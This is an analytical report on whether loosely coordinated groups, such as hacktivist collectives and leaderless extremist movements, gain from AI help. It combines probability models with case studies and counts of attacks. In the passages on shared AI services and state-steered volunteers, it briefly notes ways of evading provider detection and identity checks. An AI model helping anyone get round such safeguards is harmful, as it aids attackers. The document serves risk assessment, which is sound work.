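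Some harms require at least one member to succeed at something unlikely and no member to leak the plan. Suppose everyone knows the plan, and each member has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of leaking. Five people then have a 22% chance of succeeding in secret, 35 people have 59%, and 100 have 36%. The inputs are invented, but for any such pair of numbers there is a size beyond which adding members lowers the chance of succeeding in secret. A few regulars of a collective can avoid this problem by planning in private, but they are then acting as a closed cell for that operation.

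### Tasks with many steps

Many serious harms take several steps that must all succeed, even when one person works alone. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten steps of a ten-step plan with a probability of 0.8^10, or 11%. At 95% per step, the probability is 60%.

Lorge and Solomon also modeled a group that pools its successes at every step, so that everyone moves on once any member gets the step right. With k members, s steps and a chance r of each member getting a step right, the group finishes with probability (1 − (1 − r)^k)^s. At 80% reliability per step, two people complete the ten steps 66% of the time, and five people 99.7%. If the same five each tried the whole task alone, the chance that at least one finished would be 43%.

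A few people who check one another's work can do as well as one person with much better tools. But in an attack, unlike in a puzzle, a failed step may alert the victim. Working this way also requires people who stay to the end and someone who tracks progress, and a loose group cannot count on having either.

### When nobody can decide for the group

In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) described how groups without formal structure fare when they try to get something done, drawing on experience in the women's liberation movement, not a systematic study. She argued that there is no such thing as a structureless group. Where nobody has formal authority, a circle of friends ends up running things, and the others cannot remove them because nobody appointed them.

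Freeman thought loose groups were good for talking but poor at action, except in rare cases when the task was narrow and specific, the group was small and its members alike, they communicated constantly, and no job depended on one person's skill. The need for communication limited the group to about five people, or 10 to 15 if it split into overlapping subgroups. A group that meets these conditions closely resembles a closed cell. If Freeman is right, a large collective that carries out a long and complicated operation probably has a small team inside it that did most of the work.

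AI might relax Freeman's last condition, since members who can ask a model for help with unfamiliar jobs can more easily replace one another. It could also summarise long discussions for latecomers, although it could not make anyone accept a decision. Freeman also warned that the least structured groups are the easiest for an organised faction to take over. A state that wants a front group might therefore find it easier to steer an existing collective than to create one.

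Lack of control also affects which acts take place. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N people who can each take some action without the others' consent. Each wants to act only if the action would do good on balance, so each estimates its true value V, with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, each person wrongly acts with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. The chance that at least one person acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

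If V = −1 and errors have a standard deviation of 1, each person wrongly approves 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. If V = −3, each person wrongly approves only about once in 740 cases, but the chance that at least one person in a group of 1,000 does so is still 74%.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but their reasoning also applies to people who share a narrower cause and don't want to damage it. A leader can forbid an attack that would disgust the group's supporters, while a loose collective can only disown it afterwards. Analysts who judge a collective by its typical member may therefore underestimate the worst act committed in its name. Testing whether looser groups are in fact more lethal requires counts of attacks.

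The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one person can spoil a plan. The more people know about a secret operation, the more likely it is that one of them will think it a mistake and reveal it. So open membership makes rash public acts more likely and secret operations less likely to succeed.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position vote, defer to the group or raise their own threshold for acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for each person is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four. A loose collective can adopt such a norm but cannot enforce it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents have often done good by ignoring everyone else, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that point. The point is fair for whistleblowers but less reassuring for groups whose members are choosing whom to attack.

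### What AI changes in the formulas

AI could change at least four of the quantities involved: a person's chance of succeeding at a hard task, the burden of joining in, the reliability of each step, and the amount of human labour a task needs. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They show that the same improvement can matter a great deal to one kind of actor and hardly at all to another.

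| Improvement | One person | A group that shares results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at a best-shot task rises from 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.1% → 0.5% | 1,000 members: 63% → 99% |
| The same chance rises from 0.1% to 50% | 0.1% → 50% | 1,000 members: 63% → almost 100% |
| Reliability over ten steps rises from 80% to 95% per step | 11% → 60% | Five members who pool every step: 99.7% → almost 100% |
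| Agents do 50 hours' work per hour of supervision, on a task of 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours → 20 hours | Volunteers who give two hours each: 500 → 10 |

These numbers support two opposed predictions. One is that AI strengthens loose collectives by making it easier to join, giving unskilled members something useful to do, and raising the odds that at least one member finds something worth sharing. On this view, a small gain per person is enough to strengthen a group of a thousand people.

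On the other view, AI makes loose groups unnecessary. One person who directs many AI agents has the labour of a crowd, with no other members to leak the plan or argue about the target, and no need to wait for enough people to join. As the 95% row suggests, reliable agents help most with long tasks, which crowds were never good at. A closed cell would benefit in much the same way.

Whether AI helps a loose group more than an individual depends partly on how much help it gives. Modest help favours the group, because its members can combine many small chances of success, while very strong help favours the individual, because the group was already close to certain success. An advantage for the individual looks more plausible in long, secret operations. An advantage for the group looks more plausible for harms that add up across participants, at least where more is always worse for the victim,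 because 500 people with agents can do more than one. Some of these harms also depend on real people taking part. A harassment campaign frightens its target partly because so many individuals seem to have chosen to join, though convincing fake accounts would reduce this advantage.

Neither prediction accounts for why people belong to these groups. If Bennett and Segerberg are right that taking part is rewarding in itself, people may keep joining collectives that are no longer useful, and a lone builder with strong AI may still want a crowd to use what they build. If AI strengthens collectives, more of their ordinary members should start to do skilled work, whereas if AI replaces collectives, attacks of a given size should involve fewer people. An experiment comparing individuals with AI to teams without it would test part of the second prediction.

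### Where the arithmetic breaks

The biggest problem with the best-shot numbers is that they are all calculated as if members fail independently. If 1,000 people put the same question to the same AI model, and it either helps all of them or none, they have in effect made one attempt. Their chance of success is then 0.1%, rather than the 63% that independent attempts would give. If they split up among five models whose failures are unrelated, it is 0.5%.

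Real members' attempts would fall somewhere between fully independent and identical, because people word their requests differently, models vary their answers, and some people know things that the model does not. But the more a collective relies on a single system, the less its size helps in a best-shot task, where one success is enough. The average stays at one success per thousand attempts, but the successes cluster, so that usually nobody succeeds and occasionally everybody does. A long record without a breach is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may appear to a developer.

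When every member of a group has to get something right, the group does better if its members succeed or fail together. If 100 people each do their part correctly 99% of the time, independently, there is a 37% chance that all of them do. If they always succeed or fail together because they follow the same model's instructions, the chance is 99%. Shared AI advice could also weaken the unilateralist's curse, which depends on people making different mistakes. Members who ask the same model whether an attack is a good idea will tend to get the same answer, which might restrain the rash ones or mislead everyone at once.

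A shared AI service also adds a risk to secrecy, because the company that runs it may notice what its users are doing, and one discovery could expose many of them. If five people each have a 1% chance of leaking a secret, they keep it with 95% probability. A 30% chance that the provider detects them lowers this to 67%. Running an open-weight model on their own computers removes the risk of detection by the provider.

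The average value of p can also mislead. An average of 0.1% might mean that everybody has a 0.1% chance per attempt, or that one person in a thousand is an expert who always succeeds and the rest never do. Either way, a random group of 1,000 people making one attempt each has a 63% chance of at least one success. If everybody tries ten times, the first kind of group almost certainly succeeds, while the second stays at 63% because its success depends on whether an expert has joined. Uplift for novices could make a large difference to the first kind of group, but it matters to the second only if it is large enough to turn a novice into something like the missing expert.

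## Hacktivist collectives from 2008 to 2026: cases and counts

If the theory is right, a loose collective should be good at flooding websites with traffic and bad at long, secret operations, and any large group that manages something difficult should have a small team inside it. Hacktivists are a good test because they publicize what they do.

Case histories can show that something is possible, and sometimes who did the work, but not how often it happens, since people mostly write about the groups that made news. Counts correct for this bias, but they include only attacks that somebody noticed or publicly claimed, and they rarely identify the attacker.

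### Anonymous and LulzSec

Anonymous began as a culture more than a group. Anderson and Fisher, in an article for the British research group Corporate Watch, trace it to the chat channels of the 1990s hacker scene and to 4chan, an image board where people post without names. It turned political in January 2008, when the Church of Scientology tried to remove a leaked video of Tom Cruise from the web. Participants flooded the church's websites with traffic and made prank calls to its offices. In February several thousand people, many in Guy Fawkes masks, protested outside its buildings in dozens of cities. Two young Americans later went to prison for flooding the websites. The websites recovered, and the lasting effect was bad publicity for the church, much of it from the lawful protests.

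Operation Payback began in September 2010 with denial-of-service attacks on film and music industry bodies that fought file-sharing. In December, participants attacked PayPal, Visa and MasterCard, which had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Thousands of volunteers ran a simple program that flooded the targets' websites with traffic. The Visa and MasterCard websites went down for hours, though card payments mostly continued. British prosecutors later put the cost to PayPal at £3.5 million.

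According to participants, however, most of the traffic came from botnets (networks of hijacked computers) that a few people controlled. Flooding a website is an additive task, but two or three contributors can still supply most of the traffic. The other participants gave the botnet operators a cause and an audience, and gave the police many more people to investigate. Arrests followed in 2011.

LulzSec split off from Anonymous in May 2011 and lasted about fifty days. Its six core members broke into systems at Sony Pictures and the US broadcaster PBS, published what they found, and briefly knocked the CIA's public website offline. They were a closed cell with a large audience, not a loose collective. Even with so few members, the group could not keep its secrets. The FBI arrested one of the six, Hector Monsegur, in June 2011, and he informed on the others. US prosecutors announced charges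 against them in March 2012.

Participants insisted that nobody led Anonymous. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman followed the group's online debates for years (Bozzini 2015, *Gabriella Coleman on the ethnography of digital politics*). In a chat log she published in Limn, a reporter asks who represents Anonymous, and a participant replies that anyone who tries to define this is "talking out of his ass". Coleman remarks in the same log that we mostly learn about the media from their search for a leader.

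A group without an acknowledged leader can still have an inner circle. In *Complex contention*, Uitermark (2016) drew on ethnographic research and found that dominant groups formed at various points in Anonymous's history, concentrated power and later dissolved, although participants rejected hierarchy on principle. Freeman described similar inner circles in the women's movement, but those in Anonymous were temporary. The aims of Anonymous were unstable too. In *Retour sur Anonymous*, Loveluck notes that participants presented themselves as masked vigilantes as well as activists, and that theories of social movements are hard to apply to such a changeable identity. A threat model of Anonymous would have needed to specify a period, because the group's skills and targets depended on who was influential at the time.

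### The IT Army of Ukraine

The IT Army of Ukraine formed a couple of days after Russia's invasion on 24 February 2022, when the Ukrainian government called on sympathetic hackers to join. It centred on a public Telegram channel that had over 300,000 subscribers at its peak. Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, collected the channel's posts up to the end of June, 441 announcements and nearly 58,000 replies. On most days the organisers posted lists of Russian targets, 3,845 in all, and they also supplied tools and instructions for denial-of-service attacks. They could not order subscribers to do anything, so the public side of the IT Army fits the definition of a loose collective. It was not a front group, because the state backed it openly.

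The organisers said they had disrupted banks, exchanges and cinemas, and that important Russian sites had to shut out foreign visitors. Some of this is plausible. Vu and colleagues found several targets offline, including the website of Russia's constitutional court, but did not try to measure how many stayed down for long. About 31% of the internet addresses on the target lists also appeared in a separate record of denial-of-service attacks, though few appeared there on the day they were announced as targets. Only 59 of the 3,845 targets matched a defacement, in which an attacker replaces a website's content with a message, and none matched on the day the organisers named them, so defacers evidently chose their own targets.

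Far fewer people participate than subscribe. The first instructions for attacking Russia's payment system, on 9 March, got 240,000 views and 421 replies from 197 people. Some of the viewers who did not reply certainly joined in. Hundreds of users at one Czech university attacked Russian targets for a week, but the security team there reported a negligible effect on the university's network, which suggests that each user sent very little traffic.

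Interest soon fell. The organisers posted 40 announcements on 27 February and fewer than ten a day after two weeks. Later instructions drew about a quarter as much engagement as the first, and the organisers increasingly reused old targets. One defacer told Vu and colleagues that friends had tried to help the IT Army but switched to the Russian side because they felt badly treated. The defacer said that volunteers did most of the attacks and got no credit. Olson's argument would predict that a group with little to offer except status loses people when it gives them too little of it.

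The IT Army had already removed most of the need for skill by handing out free tools with instructions, but people still drifted away. A tool that makes attacks easier provides little uplift when people no longer want to attack.

### NoName057(16)

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16), which appeared in March 2022, has kept its volunteers active for much longer. They install a program called DDoSia, which directs their computers at targets chosen by the organisers. US prosecutors say the group ranked its volunteers on a daily leaderboard and paid the best of them in cryptocurrency. The software coordinates the timing of the attacks, and poor timing was part of the problem in Ringelmann's weight-pulling experiments. The payments are an example of Olson's rewards that go only to contributors.

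ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that NoName057(16) had the highest tempo of attacks of any hacktivist group targeting EU countries in the year to mid-2025, and attributed this to the group's crowd-sourced model. The group attacked ministries, parliaments, town councils, banks and transport companies, often just after a government had promised aid to Ukraine. It once targeted Belgium's electoral infrastructure for seven consecutive days.

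ENISA found almost no confirmed outages from the group's attacks and suspects that they are partly an information operation. If so, the organisers want headlines about an attack on a parliament's website, and it hardly matters to them whether anyone had trouble loading the page.

NoName057(16) was still active in the second half of 2025 despite police operations against it, according to figures from the security firm NetScout reported in Advanced Television's *EMEA under siege from persistent hacktivist groups* (2026). It also has support from the Holy League, an alliance of about 70 pro-Russian and pro-Palestinian hacktivist groups announced in July 2024. After Spain arrested people linked to DDoSia, the League attacked Spanish targets, and NoName057(16) then claimed attacks on Israeli targets as thanks. This kind of persistence is unusual because arrests in one group brought in members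 of others who had never worked with those arrested.

### Water and industrial systems

Most hacktivists attack websites, but some of the names they use have also turned up in attacks on physical equipment.

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers broke into Israeli-made controllers at several US water utilities. One utility near Pittsburgh switched a pumping station to manual operation, with no known danger to the water supply. About a week later, US and Israeli agencies issued an advisory that tied the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. In January 2024 the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility for water tank overflows in small Texas towns that spilled tens of thousands of gallons. ENISA calls this group "faketivist" and says that Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, operated it. US prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that military intelligence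 had founded, funded and directed the group.

Pro-Iranian groups mobilised after the strikes on Iran in February 2026, and attacks on water and industrial systems followed. Given what investigators learned about CyberAv3ngers, a claim by a group with an activist name is not enough to attribute such attacks to volunteers.

The Z-Pentest Alliance, another pro-Russian group, claimed to have broken into energy and water control systems in Italy, Czechia, Poland and other EU countries. It published videos of its members changing settings. ENISA reports no significant operational effect and thinks the group released the videos mainly to frighten people.

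Waterfall Security's *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counted 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects on heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ransomware declined, while attacks by "nation-state and hacktivist" actors doubled. Waterfall sells protection for industrial systems, and a security firm's total is only a lead for further research. The report also puts states and hacktivists in a single category, and even a specialist who tracks these incidents may be unable to separate them.

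### Whether the dangerous groups are all front groups

These cases are a serious objection to the claim that AI threat models neglect loosely coordinated groups. When a "collective" has had physical effects, investigators have tended to find a military or intelligence service behind it. Attacks that volunteers actually carried out have usually made a website unavailable to some people for an afternoon. AI threat models already cover states, so on this view they already cover the collectives worth worrying about.

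| Name | Who steered it | Who did most of the work | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous (Operation Payback) | Participants with influence in the chat channels | A few botnet owners, by participants' accounts | Websites of payment companies down for hours |
| LulzSec | Its six core members | The same six | Stolen data published, some websites offline |
| IT Army of Ukraine | Organisers with state backing | Volunteers | Some websites offline, with no reliable total |
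| NoName057(16) | Organisers whom US prosecutors tie to a Russian state-created body | Volunteers' computers, through DDoSia | Almost no confirmed outages |
| Cyber Army of Russia Reborn | Russian military intelligence, according to US prosecutors | Not clear, probably a few skilled people | Water tanks overflowed |
| CyberAv3ngers | Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to US and Israeli agencies | Not clear, probably a few skilled people | Controllers disabled at water utilities |

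The table supports the objection. All the physical effects come from the last two rows, where a state was behind the group and a crowd added nothing obvious to the intrusion itself. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, writes that many publicly disclosed attacks on industrial systems come from hacktivists or from state-sponsored groups posing as hacktivists, and gives NoName057(16) as an example of the latter.

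However, some of the link between how dangerous a group is and state control may reflect which groups get investigated. Governments focus on groups that have done damage or attacked something sensitive, so they are less likely to find state ties behind minor attacks, such as the defacement of a shop's website.

Claims of state backing can also be false. Z-Pentest advertised an association with Sandworm, which would make it look much more frightening, but ENISA doubts the claim. ENISA also reports cases of people impersonating NoName057(16). It suspects that the Infrastructure Destruction Squad, a persona that emerged in June 2025, may belong to Russian state hackers, but says it is too early to assess. ENISA describes Keymous+, one of the most active "hacktivist" names in Europe, as a for-hire group, and several pro-Russian groups have launched ransomware businesses. So a name on Telegram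 could belong to activists, spies or criminals, and the people behind it may change.

Those who think loose collectives still matter also argue that a state that steers volunteers still needs them, because they add people and help hide its involvement.

Large numbers of volunteers add less to a group's capacity for harm than they may seem to. DDoSia shows that organisers can keep a volunteer force working for years, and prosecutors allege that staff of an IT organisation that the Russian president set up in 2018 helped to develop the program. The volunteers enabled the organisers to claim attacks steadily, but they caused very little disruption. That may be enough for propaganda, but it falls far short of the severe harms in AI developers' frameworks.

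States gain more from the cover these groups provide, though how much varies. CyberAv3ngers' cover lasted about a week, while NoName057(16) was active for more than three and a half years before US prosecutors publicly tied it to the Russian state. During that time, European governments faced attacks that might have been the work of private citizens, which makes a diplomatic or legal response harder. Genuine volunteers make the cover more convincing, because some of the people police arrest really are just volunteers.

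For AI threat models, the force of the objection depends on who in such a group would use the AI. If the organisers use an AI model to write the shared program and the volunteers only lend their computers, a state-centred threat model covers the important part. If the volunteers use AI models themselves, it does not, because AI helps them in different ways than it helps trained intelligence officers. A state that steers volunteers could also spread its requests across their accounts to get past identity checks.

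So the objection holds for attacks on industrial systems, where evaluators can reasonably treat most activist names as possible fronts for states, but not for loose collectives in general. Nobody has shown that a state ran Anonymous or the many small groups in the counts.

### How quickly people lost interest in two wars

Vu and colleagues at Cambridge and other British universities tested the popular prediction that volunteer hackers would become a significant force in the war in Ukraine. They studied defacements and denial-of-service attacks, which people without much skill can carry out with ready-made tools.

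They collected defacements from five online archives where attackers post the sites they have defaced. After removing duplicates and claims they could not verify, they counted 274,963 defacements worldwide between January and June 2022. For denial-of-service attacks, they used 1.7 million records from a network of decoy servers, which log an attack when somebody tries to use them to amplify traffic. They also analysed the IT Army's channel and interviewed two defacers whose teams had attacked Russian or Ukrainian sites. In *Yet Another Diminishing Spark*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2025) repeated most of this design, without the interviews, for the war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

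| | Ukraine | Gaza |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to June 2022 | August 2023 to January 2024 |
| Defacements of each side | Russia 4,340; Ukraine 1,559 | Israel 1,791; Palestine 25 |
| Peak day in the first weeks of the war | 209 on Russian sites, on the day of the invasion | Nearly 140 on Israeli sites, 12 days after the attack |
| Share by the ten most active defacers | 54% against Russia, 40% against Ukraine | 56% |
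| Messages that took a side | About 7% | About 31%, nearly all pro-Palestinian |
| When interest faded | About two weeks for defacements, a month for denial-of-service attacks | About three weeks for defacements, a month for denial-of-service attacks |
| Subscribers to the main volunteer channel | Over 300,000 | About 13,000 |

Both wars drew an immediate reaction. The share of recorded defacements worldwide that hit Russia rose from 0.6% to 14.5% overnight. In the Gaza study, Vu and colleagues compared daily counts before the war, in its first weeks and afterwards, and found a large statistical effect for defacements of Israeli sites. Then people lost interest. One defacer interviewed about Ukraine said, "I join fast and leave fast." Three weeks after the Hamas attack, only about five defacers were still hitting Israel. The Cyber Army of Palestine, a volunteer group modelled on the IT Army,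 went from about 25 announcements a day to almost none.

The attacks were also few and hit unimportant targets. Russia and Ukraine together accounted for only 2% of defacements worldwide over the six months, and most victims were whatever vulnerable sites a scanning program found. Nearly half of the defacements in the two countries carried messages meant purely for amusement or reputation. Some defacers attacked the side they supported, including one who left a note on a Russian website saying that he had "secured" the domain and loved Russia.

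A few people accounted for much of what looked like a mass movement. One defacer carried out 178 of the 209 attacks on Russian sites on the first day. In May 2022 the daily count jumped to 771, but 764 of those attacks came from one attacker, who had broken into a server that hosted 760 websites. A researcher who looked only at the totals would have reported a new wave of volunteers. Oliver and Marwell's point about a few enthusiasts seems to hold for attacks as well as for shared tools.

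The timing loosely fits Granovetter's threshold model. The number of people defacing Russian sites peaked at 22, two days after the number of defacements peaked, and the interviewees described a call to join in after the first flurry. So some people probably joined because others had. But people who join in Granovetter's model stay, whereas most of the defacers lost interest and left because they had run out of targets or the news had moved on. One also became afraid of arrest.

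These studies are limited in what they can rule out. The decoy servers detect only one kind of denial-of-service attack and miss traffic sent directly from volunteers' computers or from botnets, so they may have missed much of what the IT Army did. Vu and colleagues excluded state attacks and also leaks of stolen data, which made headlines throughout the war in Ukraine and which they think require more commitment. Two interviewees are too few to represent a whole community.

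Incident counts can also understate the importance of rare attacks. During the Gaza war, a pro-Palestinian group called AnonGhost made a fake version of an app that warns Israelis of incoming rockets. It sent users false alarms and collected their personal data. This would be a single entry in an incident count, but it interfered with warnings people relied on to stay alive. The Cambridge data can support the claim that the typical volunteer is harmless and soon bored, but they can't establish how bad the worst act by a committed few might be. The unilateralist's curse suggests that this worst act should be the main concern.

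### Why hacktivists dominate official totals

Hacktivists account for most of Europe's recorded incidents, although the Cambridge studies make them look marginal. In its 2025 edition, ENISA attributed 79% of the EU incidents it recorded to hacktivists. The newest edition (ENISA, 2026) classes 57.3% of incidents in 2025 as "ideology-driven", 29.3% as financially motivated and 5.9% as state espionage.

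Hacktivists' share of incidents fell from 79% to 57.3% between the two editions, but the number of hacktivist incidents rose from roughly 3,850 to 4,730 because the total sample grew from 4,875 to 8,257. The lower share therefore does not show that hacktivists are giving up. The two periods also overlap by six months, and the categories may differ. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the later sample as coming mainly from open sources.

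Neither percentage is a good measure of harm. In the 2025 edition, 91.5% of the hacktivist incidents were denial-of-service attacks, 5.1% were claimed intrusions and 3.4% were data breaches. For Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, which looked slightly more disruptive than the other groups, about 1.5% of attacks led to a confirmed slowdown or outage. For NoName057(16), the figure was close to zero. ENISA counted only explicitly confirmed disruptions, and targets have little reason to announce a brief website outage. The true share is therefore probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for disruption to be common.

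In the 2026 edition, ENISA judges that financially motivated attacks, especially ransomware, did the most damage in the short term. Pogorelec cites an example from the report, a ransomware attack on one Swedish IT supplier that affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. A table of incidents may give that attack no more weight than an afternoon-long denial-of-service attack on one town council's website.

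The 2025 edition also attributes 63.1% of attacks to NoName057(16), 14.1% to Keymous+, 12.1% to Dark Storm Team, 7.9% to Mr Hamza and 2.8% to RipperSec. These percentages are evidently shares of the attacks claimed by the top five groups, because they add up to exactly 100% even though at least 88 groups claimed attacks in the EU. NoName057(16)'s share of all hacktivist attacks must therefore be lower than 63.1%, though ENISA still treats the group as the most prolific.

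The other 83 or more groups look like the volunteers in the Cambridge data. ENISA describes groups that appear after a political announcement, claim attacks for a few days or weeks, and vanish. One, Fredens of Security, attacked four countries between 12 and 15 December 2024 after those countries had promised help to Ukraine, and ENISA saw nothing else from it. The members of a group that lasts four days are hard to arrest, but they have no time to learn anything or build a tool that others could use. The few groups that last have organisers, a platform or paying customers.

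Security firms publish much larger counts, which call for caution because the firms sell protection and rarely let outsiders check their data. NetScout counted more than 3.3 million denial-of-service attacks on Europe, the Middle East and Africa in the second half of 2025, according to Advanced Television. Keymous+ carried out 249 between February and September. Even if all 249 had fallen in the second half of the year, they would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the attacks NetScout counted. Most denial-of-service attacks go unclaimed, so datasets built from open sources miss them. Hacktivists probably have a large share in ENISA's figures largely because they announce their attacks.

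## Online radicalisation and leaderless violence

The typical volunteer hacktivist is harmless and soon loses interest. Violent extremist movements also have many inactive sympathisers, and the few who attack people cause nearly all the harm. Some of these movements have deliberately operated without leaders, which makes them a better guide than hacktivists to the worst that people do under a shared name.

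### Leaderless resistance

Leaderless resistance is a strategy in which individuals and small cells attack for a common cause without taking orders from anyone or communicating with one another. Its best-known advocate is Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan member who published an essay on it in 1983 and again in 1992. The article *Leaderless Resistance* traces the idea further back, to an American neo-Nazi group of the early 1970s. Beam thought the police could destroy any organisation with a chain of command by planting informers in it. An informer in an isolated cell of five can betray only four others.

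Cells that do not communicate still need some way to choose targets. *Leaderless resistance today* (Garfinkel, 2003) argues that news coverage coordinates them, as sympathisers copy the attacks that get attention and forget the rest. This is a better explanation than Beam's assumption that people with the same outlook would react to events in the same way. The Earth Liberation Front, a name that radical environmentalists used from the 1990s, was coordinated roughly as Garfinkel describes. It had no membership list, but it had press officers and three published guidelines. In 1998 it claimed responsibility for a fire that destroyed $12 million of property at a Colorado ski resort.

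One of those guidelines told participants to take every precaution against harming people or animals. *Dilettantes, Ideologues, and the Weak* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) found that environmentalist groups were far less likely to kill than religious groups. A rule that nobody could enforce may therefore have restrained the people who acted under the movement's name, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of the unilateralist's curse. But the movement also attracted people who already cared about living things, so the rule may have made little difference.

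FDD (2010), an American think tank, pointed out that leaderless resistance makes civil lawsuits and racketeering prosecutions harder, and lets white separatists keep military jobs that are closed to members of racist organisations. But it also means that nobody can coordinate a campaign. Garfinkel called the strategy an admission of failure, because politics requires somebody to make decisions. He also thought that such movements were unlikely to grow less violent with time, because they have no leader who could call a truce.

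The label "leaderless" can be misleading. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against a British animal-testing company, said that it had no official members. In March 2000 protesters warned 1,700 shareholders that they might face protests, and about 250 reportedly sold their shares at once. The company's insurer dropped it in 2002 after months of harassment. Garfinkel concluded that the campaign was a clandestine organisation, because somebody had to obtain the confidential documents, run the websites and send out the dates. Hundreds of people made the phone calls, an additive task, but the campaign probably depended on a few organisers.

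### Sageman against Hoffman

In *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer, argued that the main terrorist threat to the West came from informal groups of friends who radicalised one another, often with the help of the internet, and shared little with al-Qaeda except its ideology. Bruce Hoffman of Georgetown University attacked the book in *The Myth of Grass-Roots Terrorism* (2008), arguing that al-Qaeda's leaders had regrouped in Pakistan and were again directing the most serious plots. *A Not Very Private Feud Over Terrorism* (2008), a New York Times report, quoted the view of Hoffman's side that "leaderless things don't produce big outcomes."

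Sageman and Hoffman disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggested. In his reply, Sageman said that al-Qaeda's core was still plotting but that security measures had contained it, and Hoffman accepted that self-starting groups existed. They disagreed about which mattered more. Sageman cited trial transcripts from eight countries. Hoffman complained that Sageman had not published the data behind his book, and pointed to the London bombings of July 2005 and the 2006 plot against transatlantic airliners, where evidence of direction by al-Qaeda had kept emerging afterwards.

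Those two cases are a problem for anyone who classifies groups by how they look in the first weeks of an investigation, because a cell with outside training, like a front group, can appear spontaneous.

According to the US National Institute of Justice (2009), the police should share intelligence and track people who trained abroad if Hoffman was right, and work with local communities if Sageman was right. An earlier study by the institute had found evidence for both kinds of organisation.

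Later attacks also gave evidence for both men's views. The Islamic State organised the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people. Eight months later a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86, and investigators found no sign that the group had directed him. In 2019 a man who had absorbed much of his ideology online killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Nice and Christchurch both exceed the 50 deaths in a single incident that OpenAI counts as severe harm in its Frontier Governance Framework, so leaderless violence can cause harm on a scale that developers say they care about. But neither attacker needed AI or any rare skill. No leaderless attack has come close to the nearly 3,000 deaths of 11 September 2001.

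### Whether hierarchies kill more

Individual cases cannot show which kind of group is deadlier overall. *The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) compared terrorist organisations and found that size, ideology, control of territory and connections to other groups predicted how many people an organisation killed, while state sponsorship and age did not. A loose collective can be large and well connected, but it rarely holds territory.

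In *Organizing for Resistance*, Heger, Jung and Wong (2012) provide the most direct test of how a group's structure affects its lethality. They expected hierarchies to be more lethal because a single leadership sets the agenda, can punish careless or disloyal members, and can train specialists. They used Global Terrorism Database records of about 20,000 attacks between 1970 and 2010, and defined lethality as the number of people killed or injured in an attack.

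Nobody had recorded the structure of these groups, so Heger and colleagues inferred it. They treated a group as hierarchical if it had few bases, ideally one, and also provided services such as health care or schooling. A stricter measure also required the group to be nationalist. They controlled for religion, state funding, suicide attacks, civilian targets and the country's type of government.

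| Measure of hierarchy | Average casualties per attack, hierarchical groups | Average, other groups | Ratio after controls | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, provides services | 8.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 to 4.2 |
| Centralised, provides services, nationalist | 11.1 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.8 to 4.5 |

The first result is uncertain because its range includes 1, which would mean no difference, and it weakened slightly further when Heger and colleagues left out groups affiliated with al-Qaeda. The second is much firmer, but it may reflect nationalism as much as structure. Heger and colleagues argue that nationalists have a reason to organise like a state because they want to form one. This is plausible, but it makes the effects of nationalism and structure hard to separate.

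The median attack by a hierarchical group killed or injured one person, against two for the other groups, so a minority of very severe attacks accounts for the hierarchies' higher average. For the ratios, Heger and colleagues excluded the handful of attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, which accounted for over 15% of all casualties. This is a normal way to stop a few extreme cases from dominating a regression, but it also removes the kind of event that AI developers' threat models are mainly about.

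A bigger difficulty for this topic is that the models cover only 57 groups, all established enough to have a name, a known base and an entry in official terrorist lists. The study therefore compares more centralised organisations with less centralised ones. It provides almost no evidence about online channels of strangers, and applying its results to them means assuming that the trend continues well beyond the data.

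Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that larger and more experienced groups killed more people because they attacked more often. Their individual attacks were no deadlier. If the same holds for loose movements, growth should bring more attacks of about the same severity, and a developer that considers only the worst single incident would miss most of the increase in deaths.

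It is also uncertain whether loose structure itself makes groups less lethal. Kilberg (2012), in *A Basic Model Explaining Terrorist Group Organizational Structure*, coded the structure of the 246 most prolific terrorist groups between 1970 and 2007 and described it as a compromise between security and efficiency. A group under heavy police pressure may loosen its structure to survive, and the same pressure makes attacks harder to carry out. Loose groups could therefore be less lethal partly because they face more police pressure.

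Heger and colleagues used the history of ETA, the Basque separatist group, to examine whether a group's structure affects its violence. Under Franco's dictatorship, ETA was a set of quarrelling factions and cells. In 1961 one cell carried out ETA's first violent action without consulting the others. The action hurt nobody, but the government arrested and tortured more than 100 members and drove another 100 into exile. This is a near-textbook case of the unilateralist's curse. A more centralised wing later won control and set up separate offices for finance, intelligence and operations. ETA killed about 81 people a year from 1978 to 1980, compared with about seven a year in the decade before.

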